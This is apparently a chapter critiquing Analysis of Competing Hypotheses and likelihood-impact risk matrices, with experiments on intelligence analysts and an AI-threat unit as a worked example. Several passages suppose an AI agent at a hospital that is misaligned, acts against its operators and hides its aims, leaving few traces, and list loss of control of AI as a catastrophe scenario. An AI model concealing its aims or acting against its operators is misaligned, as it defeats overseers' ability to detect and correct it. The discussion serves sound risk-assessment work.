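| **ACH score** | −2 | −1 | 0 |
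| **Base rate** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | 58% | 14% | 28% |

Out of 1,000 incidents, 700 would be accidents, 200 misuse and 100 misalignment. If the four items are independent of each other, 6.48 per cent of the accidents (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4), or about 45, would show all four. The same multiplication gives 11 cases of misuse and 22 of misalignment. So about 78 incidents would look like this one, and 45 of them, or 58 per cent, would be accidents.

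ACH ranks misalignment first and accident last, but Bayes' rule makes accident about twice as likely as misalignment. Most of the difference comes from the base rates, which the ACH score does not include. If all three explanations had equal base rates, Bayes' rule would also rank misalignment first, with a probability of 65 per cent.

Some of the gap comes from evidence that analysts discard when they use ACH. The storage clean-up is consistent with all three explanations, so an analyst would probably delete it at step 4. But it is nearly twice as likely under accident as under either of the other two, and deleting it lowers the probability of an accident from 58 to 44 per cent.

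Both methods can also count the same fact twice. If the agent compiles its final report from the activity log, the report was bound to leave out anything that happened while the log was off. The fourth item then adds nothing to the second, and an analyst should not count both. Removing the fourth item raises the probability of accident to 72 per cent and lowers that of misalignment to 17 per cent. Bayes' rule can handle linked evidence, but only if the analyst notices the link. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. This tendency was stronger when the experimenters made the overlap more obvious.

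Nobody knows how often AI agents are misaligned, and the figure of 10 per cent could easily be wrong. But the unit can use the same calculation to find how wrong it would have to be to change the ranking. If misuse stays at 20 per cent, misalignment overtakes accident once its base rate passes about 18 per cent. The analysts can then argue about whether the true figure is above or below 18 per cent, which is more useful than arguing about whether a cell should contain −1 or −2. Heuer's chapter already contains part of this approach, because he suggests that analysts sometimes replace the pluses and minuses with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true.

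### The 2018 trial

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly assigned 25 to take an ACH course and then use the technique. The other 25 worked however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, and the story included a truth serum to rule out lies. If the 12 facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46 per cent for the Conda tribe, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda.

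| | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | .29 | .24 |
| Correlation between the rated and actual usefulness of the 12 facts | .68 | .17 |

The analysts who had no technique made smaller errors, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .14), as could the differences in the sum and in the correlation with the correct order. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it. The trial therefore doesn't show that ACH made people less accurate, but it does make a large benefit on this task very unlikely.

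Both groups did badly. They beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which would have had an average error of 0.33, but they did worse than someone who ignored the evidence and wrote 25 per cent for every tribe, whose error would have been 0.135. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' answers contained very little information about which tribes were more likely, and that this made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

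ACH users were much better at judging which facts were useful, probably because the table makes an analyst compare each fact with every hypothesis. Yet this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Among analysts who used no technique, those who judged usefulness well also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −.42), but among ACH users there was almost no connection (−.10). Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH users judged the facts well but then combined their judgments with a crude adding rule. They had not predicted this result and say that it needs replication.

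The largest improvement came from arithmetic the researchers did after the analysts had answered. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to sum to 1, which cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15 and removed nearly all the difference between the groups. They then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts achieved most of the gain from averaging all 50.

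Much of that 61 per cent reduction in error came from cancelling out noise. When Mandel and colleagues treated random numbers the same way, the error fell by a similar proportion. The average of many random answers, once adjusted, is close to 25 per cent for each tribe. Answering 25 per cent for each tribe gives an error of 0.135, which is 59 per cent below the 0.33 for raw random numbers.

The more encouraging result for ranking is that averaging the answers of more analysts also put the tribes in a more accurate order, while averaging more random answers did not, so individual analysts evidently knew a little about the order. But the trial used only one problem with one set of correct answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other problems, let alone to AI threats.

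### What the analysts did with the technique

ACH may have failed because the analysts didn't really use it. For *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the analysts' written notes from the same trial. Only five of the 25 ACH users ranked the tribes by the evidence against them, as the course had taught. Nineteen counted evidence both for and against, as did most of the analysts without a technique.

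The notes show some good habits among the ACH users. Twenty-three of them listed all 12 facts, compared with 17 of the others, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on particular facts or assumptions, compared with one. But only three ACH users used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the other group. Nine ACH users and eight of the others correctly chose the Conda, which is about a third of each group, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

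Applied to the figures the analysts were given, three reasonable readings of the ACH instructions all fail to produce the correct order. Suppose an analyst gives −2 for any characteristic of the man that only 10 per cent of a tribe share, −1 for any that 25 per cent share, and 0 for anything more common. Every tribe then scores −7. If the analyst also gives −1 where 40 per cent share the characteristic, the Dengo, who are actually the second most likely, drop to last place and the other three tie. If she keeps the original ratings but deletes the two facts that count against every tribe, the Conda and the Dengo tie for first. Dhami and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 ACH users had at least one tie in their ranking, compared with three of 16 in the other group.

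The missing base rates hurt accuracy even more. An analyst who combined all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the tribes' shares of the population would rank the Acanda as the most likely tribe, at 36 per cent, when they are actually the least likely, at 8 per cent. An ACH user could have entered the tribe's small size as evidence against it, but the eight steps include no instruction to do so.

According to Dhami and colleagues, analysts following an official British handbook score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, from 0 to 4, and add up all the scores. This method improves on ACH by counting supporting evidence, but it isn't ACH, so two analysts could both report using ACH after following opposite rules.

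### Experiments with other tasks

The tribal problem gave analysts exact percentages, which real intelligence rarely contains. Karvetski and Mandel therefore ran an experiment with vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used phrases such as "likely" and official reliability codes for informants, from "completely reliable" to "reliability cannot be judged". Each participant first translated these terms into numbers, so the researchers could compare their later answers with the answers Bayes' rule gives for those numbers.

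There was no correct answer, so the experiment tested coherence, not accuracy. ACH made no difference to how closely people followed Bayes' rule. Both groups were far too cautious. After the researchers adjusted the answers to sum to 1, the answers were on average 13 percentage points from an even chance, whereas the participants' own numbers implied 33. ACH also didn't make people more likely to choose the hypothesis they had just called more probable.

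The six cases formed three pairs. Within each pair, Karvetski and Mandel swapped the two hypotheses and changed nothing else, so a consistent person would give mirror-image answers. ACH users' answers differed by an average of 0.22 between the two cases in a pair, compared with 0.18 for the others. The difference is small and just short of statistical significance (p = .051), but ACH's supporters expect it to make analysis more consistent, and in this sample its users were less consistent.

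ACH users also gave weight to evidence that deserved none. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, their claim that a suspect is a gang member shouldn't change anyone's judgement. In their tables, users gave such claims about 30 per cent of the weight of a completely trustworthy one, so three of them could nearly cancel it out. Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from people working without ACH, who may have made the same mistake.

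Giving analysts Bayes' rule to use instead of ACH may not be enough. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure that broke Bayes' rule into steps. Neither made people more accurate or helped them with correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. As in the 2018 trial, adjusting and averaging the answers afterwards produced large gains. The averaged answers were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the difference grew with group size.

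Training looks more promising. For *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), Mandel taught 43 analysts to draw trees of whole numbers, like the count of 1,000 incidents above. The share who consistently chose the hypothesis to which they had given the higher probability rose from 53 per cent before the training to 83 per cent afterwards. Such consistency is a minimal standard, but ACH didn't help the Canadian graduates meet it.

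Heuer might have replied that ACH is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. There is little evidence on this, and it is not much more favourable to ACH. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an early experiment in which ACH reduced the bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, who had shown less of it to start with. Only 24 people took part, spread over four conditions. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 experiment by Martha Whitesmith, which used a scenario based on the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons. In that experiment, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

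A Dutch-led team then tried ACH on 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose which further evidence to collect. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) reported that students preferred questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they were in the ACH group, so there was no bias for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the table.

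The bias may be less common among analysts than Heuer thought. In 2024, researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to reveal how they combined evidence. Two-thirds weighed evidence for and against, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 per cent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contrary evidence did.

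The same researchers tested the table's layout on 161 staff and students at a British university. People who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw the usual ACH layout or plain text. One possible reason is that people find it easier to read all the evidence about a hypothesis across a row than down a column. This was a single experiment on one small problem, but swapping the rows and columns takes little effort.

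In 2024, two reviewers examined all six published experiments on ACH and concluded that the technique as a whole had little or no benefit for the quality of judgement and might reduce it, though parts of it might help. They advised intelligence agencies to stop requiring analysts to learn or use it. One of them, Mandel, had co-written three of the six experiments, so having an independent team repeat the experiments would add more than another review. Still, the three experiments he had no part in also showed no clear benefit for experienced analysts.

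### The case for keeping it

The experiments don't test everything ACH is meant to do. In the 2018 trial the four possible tribes were printed on the page, and every analyst in the group without a technique identified all four. Heuer was worried about analysts who never think of the right explanation, or who drop it too early. His example is India's 1998 nuclear test. American intelligence had reported no sign that a test was coming. He argued that analysts using ACH would also have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would then have asked whether they could expect to see signs of it.

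The same question is useful for AI. If the unit finds no sign that the hospital's agent was hiding its aims, it should ask how likely it would have been to find one if the agent had been hiding them. An agent that was good at this would have left few traces, so finding none is consistent with misalignment and is only weak evidence against it. Steps 1 and 2 prompt analysts to ask this question, but none of the experiments shows whether analysts who follow these steps get better answers.

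Mandel and colleagues respond to the criticism that their trial was artificial by arguing that real problems are even harder. This is convincing about the scoring rule, whose faults are mathematical and will occur on any problem, but much less so about the search for hypotheses, which the trial made unnecessary.

Defenders of ACH can also quote Heuer: "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He called the count of minuses a rough ranking and told analysts who disagreed with it to look for whatever they had left out. They can therefore argue that the example in which ACH prefers the hypothesis with hardly any support is unfair, because a sensible analyst would overrule the score. But if analysts should trust the score only when it matches their judgement, it doesn't correct that judgement.

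The best argument for ACH is probably the record it leaves for whoever inherits the ranking. Two people who disagree can also find the exact cell where their judgments differ. But the table may be a poor record of how the analysts really reached their conclusion. Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised table, whereas all 16 of the other analysts whose work could be compared were consistent. The unit could require a written reason whenever the conclusion departs from the scores.

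Most of these experiments also tested people working alone, whereas Heuer thought ACH would help groups discuss evidence. Dhami and colleagues mention one study of nine three-person groups, but all of them used ACH, so it can't show what the technique added. Better evidence exists for other kinds of structured group work. The American intelligence agencies' research body funded four university teams to build software for such work. One system, BARD, helps a group draw a map of causes and effects, attach probabilities to it, and revise it over several rounds of comments. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, groups using the system solved reasoning problems better than individuals working without it. That comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the benefit of having several people on the problem.

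Another system from the same programme, TRACE, offered analysts help with reasoning but let them choose when to use it. In an experiment published in 2021, its users reasoned better in their written reports than people following a fixed procedure. The fixed procedure resembled ACH but had no table and counted supporting evidence, so the experiment did not test ACH itself. The result suggests that a technique can help without prescribing every step, which may matter for analysts who stop doing step 5 when they work unsupervised.

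A unit could also ask a language model to fill in the table. A model can apply the same scoring rule to every cell, which only one of the 25 ACH users in the British trial did. But the calculation with the four tribes shows that applying the rule perfectly can still produce a four-way tie. And if a model did answer better with ACH than without it, that would be weak evidence that ACH helps people. Language models often improve when a prompt makes them write out intermediate steps of almost any kind, so the gain might have nothing to do with competing hypotheses. A useful test would compare ACH with a procedure of the same length that also counts supporting evidence and base rates, then repeat the comparison with analysts.

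### Using ACH in a ranking

The unit would be mistaken to rank its five threat scenarios by their scores in an ACH table. ACH assumes that only one of the hypotheses is true, so that evidence against one makes the others more likely. But more than one threat can occur. An extremist could release a pathogen in the same year that a faulty model stopped payments and closed ports, and evidence that one of these is unlikely is no reason to worry more about the other.

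The scores would also favour scenarios that nobody had studied. Suppose researchers have run a dozen tests of whether chatbots help untrained people to make pathogens, and three suggest that they don't. The pathogen scenario then has at least three minuses. The gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems may have none and so rank first, because the scenario is so vague that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

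The unit could give each scenario its own table, with "it happens next year" and "it doesn't" as the hypotheses. This avoids both problems, but the unit couldn't rank the scenarios from the results. A good analyst would put "it doesn't" first for both the pathogen release and the network attack, so the two results would look the same even though the scenarios differ greatly in likelihood and expected harm.

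ACH is better suited to the hospital case, where the three explanations compete to account for one set of facts and the table can help analysts see which facts separate them. The evidence favours using the first four steps, perhaps with the table's rows and columns swapped, and then replacing the count of minuses with likelihoods and base rates. Analysts should keep evidence even if it is only more likely under one explanation than another. Several analysts should do this separately and average their answers.

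The result can then inform the ranking. If the unit collects 20 incidents like the one at the hospital and gives misalignment a 28 per cent chance in each, it should expect between five and six of them to be cases of misalignment, even if it can't tell which. From this the unit can start to estimate how often AI agents act against their operators' wishes, but not how much harm the next case will do.

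## Scoring likelihood and impact on a grid

A likelihood-impact matrix combines the chance of a scenario with the harm it would do. For each scenario, the analyst picks a likelihood category and a harm category, finds the cell where they meet, and reads off a score or colour.

### Building the matrix

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guide for its engineers, describes matrices with three to eight bands on each axis. Each band can be defined by just a word ("remote"), a rough description ("once a year at one site") or a range of numbers. The designer gives every cell its score or colour before anyone places a risk in it.

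Designers score the cells in different ways. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers. The International Maritime Organization adds them. An old British defence standard used classes from A to D instead of numbers. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights likelihood at 0.4 and consequence at 0.6, without any stated reason.

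Four invented scenarios, separate from the unit's five, show how much the choice matters. The matrix has these bands:

| Score | Chance in the next ten years | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

Multiplying the scores gives the following results:

| Scenario | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood × impact | Expected deaths |
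|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI failure | 20% | 100 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 |
| AI-aided attack on the power grid | 4% | 900 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 36 |
| AI-aided pandemic | 0.5% | 1 million | 2 × 5 = 10 | 5,000 |
| Loss of control of AI | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 million |

The matrix ranks the two smallest risks joint first and the largest last. Of the six pairs among the four scenarios, it ties one and orders the other five backwards, whereas random guessing would get about half of those five right.

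More careful estimates would not fix the matrix. Even if the probability of loss of control were 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected harm would still be higher than that of the power-grid attack.

### Two separate faults

One problem is range compression, which means giving the same rating to risks of very different size. The top impact band covers every death toll above 1,000, so a pandemic that kills a million people and a loss of control that kills a billion both score 5.

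The same thing can happen at the top of the likelihood scale. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example based on an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both kinds of spill are frequent enough for the highest likelihood band, so the larger one gets the higher rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times the other machine's total.

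The other fault is multiplying the scores. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, criticised a draft security standard for industrial control systems that multiplied scores in this way. He asked why the values should be multiplied rather than added. The scores are ordinal, so the designer could just as well have labelled the bands A to E, and nobody would know what B times C meant.

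Multiplication also favours middling scores. A scenario that scores 3 on both scales gets 9, while one that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact gets only 5. But if the top impact band ended at 5,000 deaths and the bottom likelihood band started at 0.04 per cent, those two cells would cover almost the same range of expected deaths, from about 0.4 to 10. Multiplication therefore penalises rare catastrophes even when the bands don't compress them.

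### Repairing the scores

The first step is to extend the impact bands upwards, with each band's upper limit set at five times the previous one. Band 5 covers 1,001 to 5,000 deaths, and band 6 goes up to 25,000. A million deaths falls in band 9 and a billion in band 13. The second step is to add the scores.

| Scoring rule | Medical failure | Power-grid attack | Pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
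| Multiply, original bands | 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Add, original bands | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Multiply, longer impact scale | 12 | 12 | 18 | 13 |
| Add, longer impact scale | 7 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 36 | 5,000 | 1 million |

Making only one of the changes still leaves loss of control in the wrong place, but making both puts the pandemic and loss of control in the right order, well above the other two scenarios.

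Adding works because the bands rise by a constant factor. Each step up either scale means roughly five times the probability or five times the deaths, so a band's number is a rounded logarithm to base 5, plus a constant. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × deaths) = log(probability) + log(deaths)

The sum of the two scores therefore follows the logarithm of expected deaths, and each extra point means about five times as many expected deaths. The medical failure and loss of control are seven points apart, which implies a ratio of 5⁷, or 78,125, compared with a true ratio of 50,000.

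Krisper objects to any arithmetic on such scores, because numbers on an ordinal scale are only labels. The objection is right for bands defined by words such as "unlikely" and "serious", but too strict for bands whose numerical edges are a constant factor apart, because their scores reflect ratios as well as order.

Some error remains because all values within a fivefold band still get the same score. Expected harm can vary by a factor of 25 within a single cell, and by the same factor between two scenarios with the same total. With tenfold bands, as the UK Ministry of Defence notes, the factor is 100. Scenarios one point apart can be in the wrong order. For example, a 24 per cent chance of 190 deaths scores 7 and a 6 per cent chance of 210 deaths scores 8, but the expected deaths are about 46 and 13. A gap of two points or more always gives the right order if every band spans a factor of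 five and the estimates are in the right bands. If scenarios fell evenly across such a five-by-five matrix, 61 per cent of pairs would be at least two points apart.

The bottom of the likelihood scale needs the same treatment as the top of the impact scale. "Under 0.2 per cent" includes both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so loss of control would score 14 at either likelihood. If the unit continues the fivefold bands downwards, 1 in a million falls in band −3 and the total is 10, one point below the pandemic. This fits the expected deaths, which are 1,000 for loss of control and 5,000 for the pandemic.

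Several fields already use scales like this. The Maritime Organization's index is designed as a logarithm of risk, and carmakers add three roughly logarithmic scores, for severity, exposure and controllability, to decide how strict a component's safety requirements should be. For AI, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets likelihood levels a factor of ten apart and combines them with harm levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9. Levine (2012) likewise argues in *Improving risk matrices* that logarithmic axes separate hazards of very different sizes better than linear ones.

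The repaired matrix is for people who can choose a band but won't commit to a number. An analyst who has already written down "0.1 per cent" and "1 billion deaths" doesn't need it, because multiplying the two figures is quicker and loses no information.

### Cox's theorem

A designer could colour the cells without doing any arithmetic. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) works out what a coloured matrix can achieve. It defines risk as probability times harm, with both measured from 0 to 1, and requires the matrix to meet three modest conditions. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, on the blog Eight to Late, explains the conditions and sketches the proof of the theorem.

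- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** If probability and harm rise together, a risk can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size get the same colour, as far as a grid allows. Cox insisted on this only for red and green, because the boundaries between cells are straight and lines of equal risk are curved.

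One consequence of weak consistency is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher probability must go with a lower harm to keep their product the same. If the two cells shared an edge, the curve through a point on that edge would pass through both cells. Some points in the green cell would then lie above the curve and some in the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones, which violates weak consistency.

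The bottom row and the left-hand column also cannot contain a red cell. Every cell there includes probabilities or harms close to zero, and therefore very small risks. If the risk is small enough, a curve of equal risk runs through the green cell in the bottom-left corner and every other cell in that row and column. A red cell there would contain risks smaller than some in the green corner.

The other two conditions then make the whole bottom row and left-hand column green. No cell in the second row or column can be red, because it would touch a green one. This leaves only one possible colouring for a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with three colours. The top-right cell is red in the smaller matrix, the top-right block of four cells is red in the larger one, and the remaining cells are yellow.

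This is a problem for ranking AI catastrophes. If likelihood is on the vertical axis, a scenario in the lowest likelihood band has to be green however many people it would kill. Loss of control in that band would be green even with a billion deaths, and if it were made red, some red risks would be smaller than some green ones. This part of the theorem doesn't apply to the repaired scale, because all its bands start above zero, but the rule that red and green can't touch still does.

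Even the permitted colourings don't separate many risks. A comparison by colour is certain to be right only when one risk is red and the other green. If probability and harm are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 12 per cent of pairs meet that condition in the three-by-three matrix and 22 per cent in the four-by-four one. The share is lower when fewer risks fall in the extreme colours, and Cox gives less than 10 per cent as an example for typical matrices. His assumption of evenly spread risks fits AI poorly, because harms can range from one death to billions, but equal bands on a linear scale would separate risks even less well over that range.

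### When a coin does better

Cox's most quoted result is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more harmful events are less likely. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, a two-by-two matrix in which a risk is high if both probability and severity are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

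Suppose that both axes split at 0.5, and that the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with severity 0.6 has probability 0.15, so the matrix rates it medium, and its true size (probability times severity) is 0.09. A risk with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, but its true size is 0.14. All the medium risks in this example are below 0.125 and all the low ones are at least that large, so someone who used the matrix to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would be wrong every time.

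The four AI scenarios also follow this pattern, since each is less likely and more deadly than the one before. A real list of catastrophes is likely to show it too, for several reasons. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that societies already work hard to prevent hazards with serious consequences, which makes them rarer. A disaster that kills millions also usually requires more things to go wrong than one that kills a hundred. The people who draw up the list strengthen the correlation by leaving out events that are both unlikely and minor. An event that was both likely and catastrophic would probably have led to emergency action already.

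Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Risks in the green cells differed by a factor of 1,000, so range compression was severe. But no infection in a higher category had a smaller calculated risk than one in a lower category. They found such reversals only after adding four invented points based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these points were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a virus rated low had an estimated risk of 10.

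A negative correlation makes reversals possible but doesn't guarantee them. The researchers used tenfold bands on both axes, which probably helped prevent reversals. They also set the severity values by judgement, in steps from 10 to 100,000, so the "true" risks are partly opinion. Their data supports using a logarithmic matrix for a rough sort, but doesn't support multiplying scores from 1 to 5.

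### Matrices in use

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how oil and gas engineers use risk matrices. According to a summary in the trade magazine JPT, *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), they searched a library of petroleum-engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They dropped 120 published before 2000 and kept the 68 that both recommended matrices and showed one. After removing repeated examples, they had 30.

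Most of the 30 papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Range compression, where losses of very different sizes fall into the same category, was also a problem. In one example from Thomas and colleagues, the top category starts at $20 million, so it would also include a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's after the Macondo blowout.

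Five of the 30 papers numbered their scales downwards, so that 1 meant the most likely or most serious. Reversing the scales this way can change the ranking when the scores are multiplied. If the four AI scenarios stay in the same cells and 1 becomes the worst score, the medical failure gets 2 × 3 = 6, the power-grid attack 3 × 2 = 6, the pandemic 4 × 1 = 4 and loss of control 5 × 1 = 5. The lowest product is now the most urgent, so the pandemic moves from third to first and loss of control from last to second. Adding the scores gives the same order whichever way the scales run.

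Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands and found that a small change could reorder the risks. Changing the bands also reorders the risks in the AI example. With tenfold impact bands (1–10 deaths, 11–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000 and over 10,000), the products become 8, 9, 10 and 5, and the pandemic again comes first. A team could get the ranking it wanted by redrawing the bands, just as it could by splitting lines on the list.

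The researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. This doesn't prove that matrices do harm, and all 30 papers came from one industry. But the arithmetic behind these reversals applies to any list of risks, including AI threats.

Krisper collected 24 problems with risk matrices and sorted them by the stage at which they arise. Four concern the choice of factors, eight the rating of each factor, four the combination of ratings, six the final ranking and two the decision. One of the more practical problems is that a small change in an estimate can cause a large change in the score at the edge of a band. If the estimated chance of loss of control rises from 0.19 to 0.21 per cent, the product of the likelihood and impact ratings in the original matrix doubles from 5 to 10.

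Krisper's count of 24 problems makes the case against matrices look stronger than it is. Some problems are counted twice, such as correlation between factors, which appears under both choosing factors and combining them. Others aren't specific to matrices. Krisper accepts that numerical methods can also leave out an important factor and must also wait years for feedback on rare events. He was also developing a numerical method of his own. His best-supported complaints are compression, reversal and arbitrary arithmetic, which anyone can check with a calculator.

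His example of reversal contains an arithmetical error. On his example scale, a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week scores 6, and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4. He puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200. The car actually leaks 26 litres a year, so the reversal is larger than he calculated.

### Multiplying a third score

Engineers often add a third factor, detectability. In failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding the ways a product can fail, they score severity, occurrence and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. A high detectability score means that the fault is hard to detect.

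The third score, detectability, can also distort the order. A fault with severity 10, occurrence 1 and detectability 6 gets 60, and so does one with severity 2, occurrence 10 and detectability 3. Braband shows that risks with the same number can differ almost a thousandfold. Krisper objects that easy detection can cut the number sharply without making the hazard any less severe. This objection is relevant to AI threats, because a company that notices within minutes that its model has been stolen may still be unable to do anything about it.

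NVIDIA uses a formula of this kind for its AI models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, on a scale from 1 to 64. Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of scores for how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins, and observability is the sum of scores for detectability and predictability.

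The formula doesn't measure how many people are harmed. A permanent, instantaneous injury to one patient has the same severity score as the sudden death of a billion people. A hazard with a very low probability can't score more than 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, however destructive it is. A common, intermittent fault that starts instantly, is hard to detect and occurs at random gets 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. The slow transfer of decisions to machines, the unit's fifth scenario, would lose points for being gradual.

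Simkin and colleagues argue that people perceive risk differently, so relative levels across models are more useful than the exact size of any one risk. But the formula gets these relative levels wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' risk management, gave NVIDIA 0 per cent for defining its risk-modelling method precisely, because it was unclear how anyone arrives at the component scores. In NVIDIA's own worked template, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after them. No combination of the permitted scores multiplies to 49, and the nearest possible result is 48.

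### What the defenders can answer

Practitioners know most of these criticisms and use matrices anyway. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, a reply to Cox, the risk consultant Talbot (2017) accepts every limitation in Cox's abstract but argues that most matter only when people use a matrix on its own. Talbot, who helped build software that includes a matrix tool, values matrices mainly because they start a discussion, keep a workshop on track and show managers a lot of information at once.

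He says that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of randomly chosen risks. This may be true when nobody has good estimates. But in the four-scenario example, the analysts already had estimates that gave the right order when multiplied, and the matrix lost some of that information.

Talbot's point about precision is better. A risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. That answers the complaint about risks that share a rating, as long as the organisation can fund work on all of them, but the unit can fund work on only two. It also doesn't answer the problem of reversal, which can keep the largest risk out of the top group.

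His claim that adding and multiplying give the same practical result is wrong. Scores of 1 and 5 have a higher sum than scores of 2 and 3 (6 against 5) but a lower product (5 against 6).

Talbot also expects independent teams to give similar ratings if the risks and bands are carefully defined. His rule that each risk should name a source, an event, an asset and a consequence would improve most lists of AI threats. But Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors gave the same leisure and travel hazards vastly different ratings, even after lengthy reflection. They traced the differences to beliefs and worldviews, so tighter definitions may not remove the disagreement.

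Talbot advises assessors to rate the worst credible outcome rather than the worst possible one, since a slip on a wet floor can kill but usually causes a bruise. This avoids exaggerating ordinary accidents, but it is risky for AI because most of the expected harm may come from outcomes that many assessors would not consider credible. The rule would remove those outcomes before anyone scored them. As an alternative, Talbot suggests listing the bruise, the serious injury and the death as separate risks, which keeps the extreme outcome in the assessment. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that this splitting makes each part look smaller.

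Other defenders want to redesign the matrix. In 2015, the safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm recommended ways to choose scales and colours, and proposed a chart with continuous axes as an alternative. The chart deals with compression and with jumps at the edges of bands because it shows each risk as a point instead of a whole cell. But it is harder to use than the matrix, because people have to supply numbers again. Some evidence suggests that better scales also help readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports that labels which rise geometrically improved comprehension when the underlying scales also rose geometrically.

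Changing the scale can't settle Wall's objection. Colours and scores express how much somebody minds an outcome, so he argues that they mean nothing unless the decision maker chose them. The Army, for example, gives consequence a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4. On scales whose bands increase by a constant ratio, this is the same as ranking risks by probability times harm raised to the power of 1.5, so a disaster with 100 times as many deaths counts as 1,000 times as bad. An official may well think that right, but it is a moral and political choice that an engineer shouldn't make by picking a weight.

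The Ministry of Defence claims less for risk matrices than most of their users do. It recommends them for an early, coarse sort and for deciding which manager must approve a risk, and says they should not be the only technique used for complex or high-consequence issues. This is sensible for a factory, where a badly scored hazard will probably turn up again in incident reports, but an AI catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the score.

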